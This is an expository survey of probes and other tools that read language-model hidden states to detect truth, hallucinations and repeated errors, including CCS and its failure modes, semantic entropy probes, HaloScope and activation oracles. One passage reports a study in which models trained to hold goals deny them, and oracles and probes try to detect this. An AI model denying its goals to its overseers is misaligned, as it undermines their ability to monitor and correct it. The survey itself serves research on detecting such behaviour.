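In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) made the gap between training and test data even larger. They trained a probe on Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" statements and applied it to solutions of mathematical word problems. They also added distracting features to some solutions at random, regardless of which solution was correct. For example, a character in the prompt might agree with one of them. The most noticeable features reduced the probe's performance. In preliminary experiments, training on more of Marks and Tegmark's simple datasets made little difference.

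Another of their tests mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good probe should give the opinions middling scores, so users can tell which answers to trust. None of the methods they tried, including several that train without truth labels, did reliably well across their tests.

Researchers have a similar dispute about training whole models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that some found easy data worked almost as well as hard data on hard tests, while others got the largest gains from the hardest examples. Those models learn new behaviour from the data, whereas a probe can only read what is already in the hidden states, so the results are weak evidence about probes.

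Probes trained on easy labels may generalize better in more capable models. In Mallen and colleagues' experiments, probes recovered a larger share of the gap when the model was more capable. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found a similar trend for negation. Probes trained on affirmative statements did better than chance on negated ones for none of six topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 3.1 8B and all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. But even the largest of these models is far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

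## Attempts to train without truth labels

A probe trained on easy questions still needs many reliable labels, so several groups have tried to replace truth labels with other signals, such as logical consistency or agreement among repeated answers.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed the best-known method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). CCS turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one text in each pair is correct, but the method doesn't use labels showing which. Researchers run the language model on both texts and save the hidden state at the last token of each, h⁺ for "Yes" and h⁻ for "No".

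The two states differ in truth, but they also differ in their last word. To remove the second difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average of all "Yes" states from each "Yes" state, and the average of all "No" states from each "No" state:

h̃⁺ = h⁺ − μ⁺ and h̃⁻ = h⁻ − μ⁻

A linear probe then turns each state into a probability that the text is true, p⁺ = σ(w · h̃⁺ + b) and p⁻ = σ(w · h̃⁻ + b). Training looks for the w and b that minimise the average over all pairs of

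[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss, which is zero when at least one of them is zero. A few cases show why the method needs both:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
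| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The confidence loss prevents a probe from answering 0.5 to everything, and the consistency loss prevents it from calling everything false. The answers in the last two rows are opposite but have the same loss, so training cannot determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used the test set's labels to choose the end with the higher accuracy, though they also describe a way to choose without labels, using statements joined by "and". For a probe that is right 71% of the time, just 25 labelled questions would be enough to identify the correct end in about 99% of cases.

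"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) on ten datasets, training on up to 600 unlabelled questions from each. Only some of the datasets concern facts. Others ask whether a film review is positive or what a text is about, so "true" means that the answer at the end of the text is the right one. Over five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer, averaged 67.2%. Logistic regression trained with labels averaged 83.7%, 12.5 points more than CCS.

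In the model UnifiedQA, starting prompts with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of the written answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the CCS probe stayed at 82–84%. The probe seemed able to find the right answer when the model wrote a wrong one. However, Burns and colleagues saw similar behaviour when the example answers were correct, so the unfamiliar format may have confused the model more than the wrong examples did.

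### Why the loss does not single out truth

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions is consistent in the same way. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question with an even number of words, and the reverse for every other question. The two probabilities would always add up to 1 and one of them would always be zero, so the loss would be zero. With 600 questions, there are 2⁶⁰⁰ ways to assign the answers, and all of them have a loss of zero.

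A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Replacing both probabilities with 1 minus themselves, on any set of questions, flips the probe's answers to those questions. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss stays at 0.01, but the confidence loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01 because the original formula favours low probabilities for no good reason. Farquhar and colleagues corrected the formula to treat high and low probabilities alike, so that the flip leaves the total loss unchanged.

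The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. In practice, a linear probe can usually express them, since with thousands of weights it can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred examples. The probe that training finds then depends on which feature is most prominent in the hidden states, and that feature may or may not be truth.

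Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS on film reviews, each followed by a claim that the review was positive or negative, using hidden states from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. With these words added, the CCS probes matched the real sentiment half the time, which is chance level. Many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

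CCS can separate pairs by their final word, even though both texts in a pair end in the same word and its effect should cancel out. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains this by supposing that the model also represents combinations of features. Suppose "positive" and "negative" texts differ by 5 along some direction when they end in "Banana", but only by 1 when they end in "Shed". The normalisation subtracts the average difference, 3, leaving +2 for every "Banana" pair and −2 for every "Shed" pair, a clean split of the kind CCS is designed to find.

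Text doesn't normally end in "Banana", so Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more natural addition. They inserted either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, after an introduction that called Alice an expert whose answers everyone copies. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have done this without representing any opinion, because they only needed to detect whether Alice's word matched the last word of the text.

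In a subtler version, Alice labeled example texts by topic and deliberately mislabeled those about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for texts about companies, while doing well on other topics. This evidence is weaker because Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result on three other models, and the simpler label-free methods in the original test were less affected.

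One of those methods takes the direction along which the differences h̃⁺ − h̃⁻ vary most and ignores consistency. In the original CCS experiments, its accuracy averaged 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods' predictions also agree more often than expected from their accuracies. Most of the benefit of CCS therefore seems to come from comparing paired texts, and little from the loss.

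CCS often did find truth on ordinary prompts, and most of the distractions were added deliberately. But someone without labels can't tell whether it has found truth or something else. Logistic regression still worked in all of these experiments, because a probe that tracked Alice's opinion would not fit labels unrelated to it. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same problem, because representing what many different groups believe helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs is about as consistent as the truth.

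### Clustering and polarity checks

To correct for this, Laurito and colleagues average the two hidden states of each pair, which cancels most of what depends on the answer, and group the averages with a clustering algorithm. They then normalise within each cluster. In the example above, "Banana" pairs and "Shed" pairs would form separate clusters, and subtracting 5 from one and 1 from the other would remove the effect of the added word.

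Cluster normalization raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral 7B from 0.53 to 0.77 when random words were added to film reviews. It raised the accuracy of a simpler unsupervised method from 0.51 to 0.81, while training with labels reached 0.94. If nearly all questions in a cluster have the same answer, however, subtracting the cluster's averages removes information about truth along with the distraction. The method also handles only features that divide the questions into groups. Laurito and colleagues say that it does not separate a model's knowledge from its representation of a character's knowledge.

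Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, set out to test CCS probes, not to improve them. They wrote pairs of a harmful claim about a social group and a safe one, and added "Yes" and "No" to each. A CCS probe thus gives four scores for each pair. One of their two measures, the contradiction index, is

p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No)

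The product of the two "Yes" scores plus the product of the two "No" scores is high when the probe accepts both claims or rejects both. If each "No" score is 1 minus the corresponding "Yes" score, then "Yes" scores of 0.85 and 0.88 give 0.77, and "Yes" scores of 0.92 and 0.14 give 0.20.

The contradiction index can expose a bad probe, but a good value doesn't show that the probe tracks truth. Some of the safe claims are the harmful ones with "not" added, and a probe that accepts every sentence containing "not" would have an index of zero on those pairs. Sadiekh and colleagues also use pairs with quite different wording, which rules out that shortcut, but a probe for social acceptability would still pass. For factual claims, the same check would catch probes that reverse on negated sentences, and it would need no labels.

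### Disagreement among answers as the label

A model that has learned the capital of France gives the same answer each time it is asked, while one that hasn't may answer Naples, Rome and Berlin. Semantic entropy measures this disagreement. Researchers sample several answers to each question, usually ten, and group them by meaning, treating two as the same if each implies the other. If the groups contain fractions s₁, s₂ and so on of the answers, the entropy is −Σ sₖ log sₖ. Ten equivalent answers give 0, a split of 6, 3 and 1 gives 0.90, and ten answers with different meanings give 2.30.

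Sampling ten answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, do it only for the training questions. They split these questions into high and low semantic entropy at the threshold that minimizes variation within the two groups, then fit a logistic regression to predict the group from a single hidden state. Once trained, the probe needs no further samples. It also works on the hidden state before the model starts to answer, though slightly less accurately.

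The probes predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95. As a check, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B background text containing the answers to trivia questions. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell as well, although it had been trained without background texts. In the biomedical dataset, many questions take a yes or a no, which leaves little room for disagreement, so the probe may have predicted entropy partly by recognising yes-or-no questions.

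The entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness labels from the same dataset. The average difference in AUROC ranged from −0.02 to +0.03 across models and answer lengths. On datasets absent from the training data, the entropy probes were better by 0.02 to 0.11. Kossen and colleagues emphasise the result on new datasets, but the same-dataset result matters at least as much to someone with a new domain. Entropy labels take computing time but no human effort, so a team can make them for each new domain and avoid relying on transfer. Labelling a thousand questions this way requires generating ten thousand short answers. Correctness labels are then needed only to check the result.

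### Mistakes that a model repeats

Disagreement among a model's answers can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) limit their claims in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to arbitrary errors, which change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They exclude misconceptions that a model has learned from its training text.

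Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these excluded cases in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They call an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the model's default answer. They tested detectors on four models and two datasets, once with only self-consistent errors and once with only varying ones. The ranges cover all eight combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
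|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe with correctness labels, other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe with correctness labels, same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was almost guaranteed to fail here, because Tan and colleagues selected errors without disagreement, and even correct answers vary a little. The labelled probes also lose accuracy, but they still find most of the signal, so hidden states contain some information about these errors that repeated sampling misses. Predicting entropy doesn't require this information, and if anything, the labels used to train an entropy probe mark a confident mistake as a good answer.

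Self-consistent errors make up a larger share of errors as models improve. As model size increased from 1 to 72 billion parameters, varying errors became much rarer, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Different models seldom make the same self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent one. The method in the last row of the table therefore benefits from a second model, but it again uses correctness labels.

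### Labels from the shape of the data

*HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) derives provisional truth labels from the positions of answers' hidden states relative to one another. It centres the hidden states of a model's unlabelled answers and finds the few directions along which the states vary most. Each answer's score is a weighted average of its squared distances from the centre along these directions. The method labels answers above a cut-off as hallucinated and the rest as true, then trains a small neural network on these labels.

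The method assumes that most answers are true and that false ones lie further from the centre. Its results depend heavily on the first assumption. Suppose that, along a single direction, true answers are at +2 and false ones at −2. If 90% are true, the centre is at 1.6, so true answers score 0.4² = 0.16 and false ones 3.6² = 12.96. With equal numbers of each, the centre is at zero and every answer scores 4. If 90% are false, the true answers get the high scores and the method labels them hallucinations. This is a real risk for obscure subjects, such as the Arab culture questions of Aijaz and colleagues, where models knew only a minority of the facts.

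On Llama 2 7B Chat, HaloScope reached an AUROC of 0.786 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.810 for the same kind of classifier trained with true labels. Semantic entropy, which relies on sampling, scored 0.622, and CCS, trained on the same answers as HaloScope, scored 0.680. TruthfulQA covers many common misconceptions, so HaloScope probably detects some of the confident mistakes that sampling misses. It is likely to miss false answers whose hidden states look typical, whether or not the model repeats those answers across samples.

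The comparison with labelled training is less impressive than it looks. Du and colleagues describe the method as free of manual annotation, but they used 100 questions with known answers to choose the layer, the number of directions and the cut-off. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, and a quarter were reserved for testing, which left about five unlabelled questions for every labelled one. A plain probe trained on those 100 labelled questions would be a more informative baseline. With about 204 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.03. Du and colleagues leave open how to train the classifier when the unlabelled answers come from a different domain than the test answers.

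### Automatic graders

A less radical option keeps truth labels but has software assign them. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) had Llama 2 7B answer more than 15,000 questions about short passages. One grader checked whether the model's answer contained the reference answer and, if not, measured how similar the two were in meaning. Another language model, Mistral 7B, read the passage and judged whether it supported the answer. The researchers trained probes mainly on Mistral's judgments, and the trained probes needed only the hidden states as input.

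Because the graders use outside information, this approach can catch mistakes that the answering model repeats every time. However, it still misses the graders' own mistakes. A search for "1998" accepts "not in 1998 but in 2001", and Mistral may be wrong about the same passages as Llama. The test labels come from the same graders, so a high test score measures a probe's agreement with them rather than its correctness. The method also still depends on existing reference answers, as does Gekhman and colleagues' automatic grading.

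### Language models that read hidden states

The methods above each train one detector for one property. A newer approach trains a language model to answer any question about hidden states in plain language. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an early version, LatentQA, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt. A commercial language model writes prompts that give the target model a trait or goal, along with questions and answers about that trait or goal. Another model then learns to answer the questions from the target's hidden states alone.

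Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a model, the oracle, to answer questions about a target model's hidden states, using a wider range of tasks than earlier work. The oracle is a copy of the target with a small set of added weights. They add the target's hidden states to the oracle's own states at placeholder tokens, then ask a question such as "Is this statement true?". The training data has about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, seven labelled classification tasks posed as yes-or-no questions, and guessing the words before or after the ones that produced the states. The guessing task makes up about 60% of the data and needs only text. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took 10 hours on an H100 chip.

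This moves most of the labelling into one large stage, after which a user can ask about a new property without collecting more data. The roughly 400,000 remaining examples include fact-checked statements, so the oracle has seen truth labels, though from few domains. With the total fixed at 400,000 examples, replacing part of the labelled data with the guessing task improved most results, which suggests that future oracles may need fewer labels. A later recipe by Choi and colleagues, used in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), includes no set of statements labelled true or false. It consists of 37.5% questions about the user, 37.5% guessing nearby text, and 25% predicting what the target model will write.

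*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns of text inversion, in which an oracle seems to read facts from the hidden states but instead reconstructs the text from them and answers from that. If it recovers "The city of Paris is in Italy", it can use its own knowledge to classify the statement as false, much as a model given the sentence directly would.

Karvonen and colleagues ruled this out by fine-tuning models on biographies of 100 invented people, each with six attributes such as a favourite food. They gave the model only "My name is" and a name, then asked the oracle for the attributes. The oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, up from 5% without training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. Asking the fine-tuned models directly worked far better, since they answered open questions correctly more than 80% of the time. Linear probes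 could not serve as a comparison, because each attribute value belonged to only three to five people. Earlier researchers had got 25% with probes on a related dataset.

Other comparisons with probes have mixed results, and they concern deception or general concepts more than facts. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), models denied goals that researchers had trained into them. On the model that was hardest for both methods, an oracle scored 0.80 and a probe 0.63, but the oracle read all 64 layers at every token and the probe only six layers of the last exchange. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned oracle can fail to name a concept that a linear probe finds in the same hidden states.

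Individual oracle answers are also hard to trust. Karvonen and colleagues found that an oracle often guesses wrong, and that it answers anyway because it was not trained to express doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) finds that an oracle's stated confidence barely predicts whether it is right. One remedy is to sample several answers and keep those that agree, but this again lets consistent mistakes through. A probe's score at least ranks its answers, so a few dozen labelled examples are enough to choose a rough cut-off. Deciding when to trust an oracle in a new domain would also require labelled examples from that domain.
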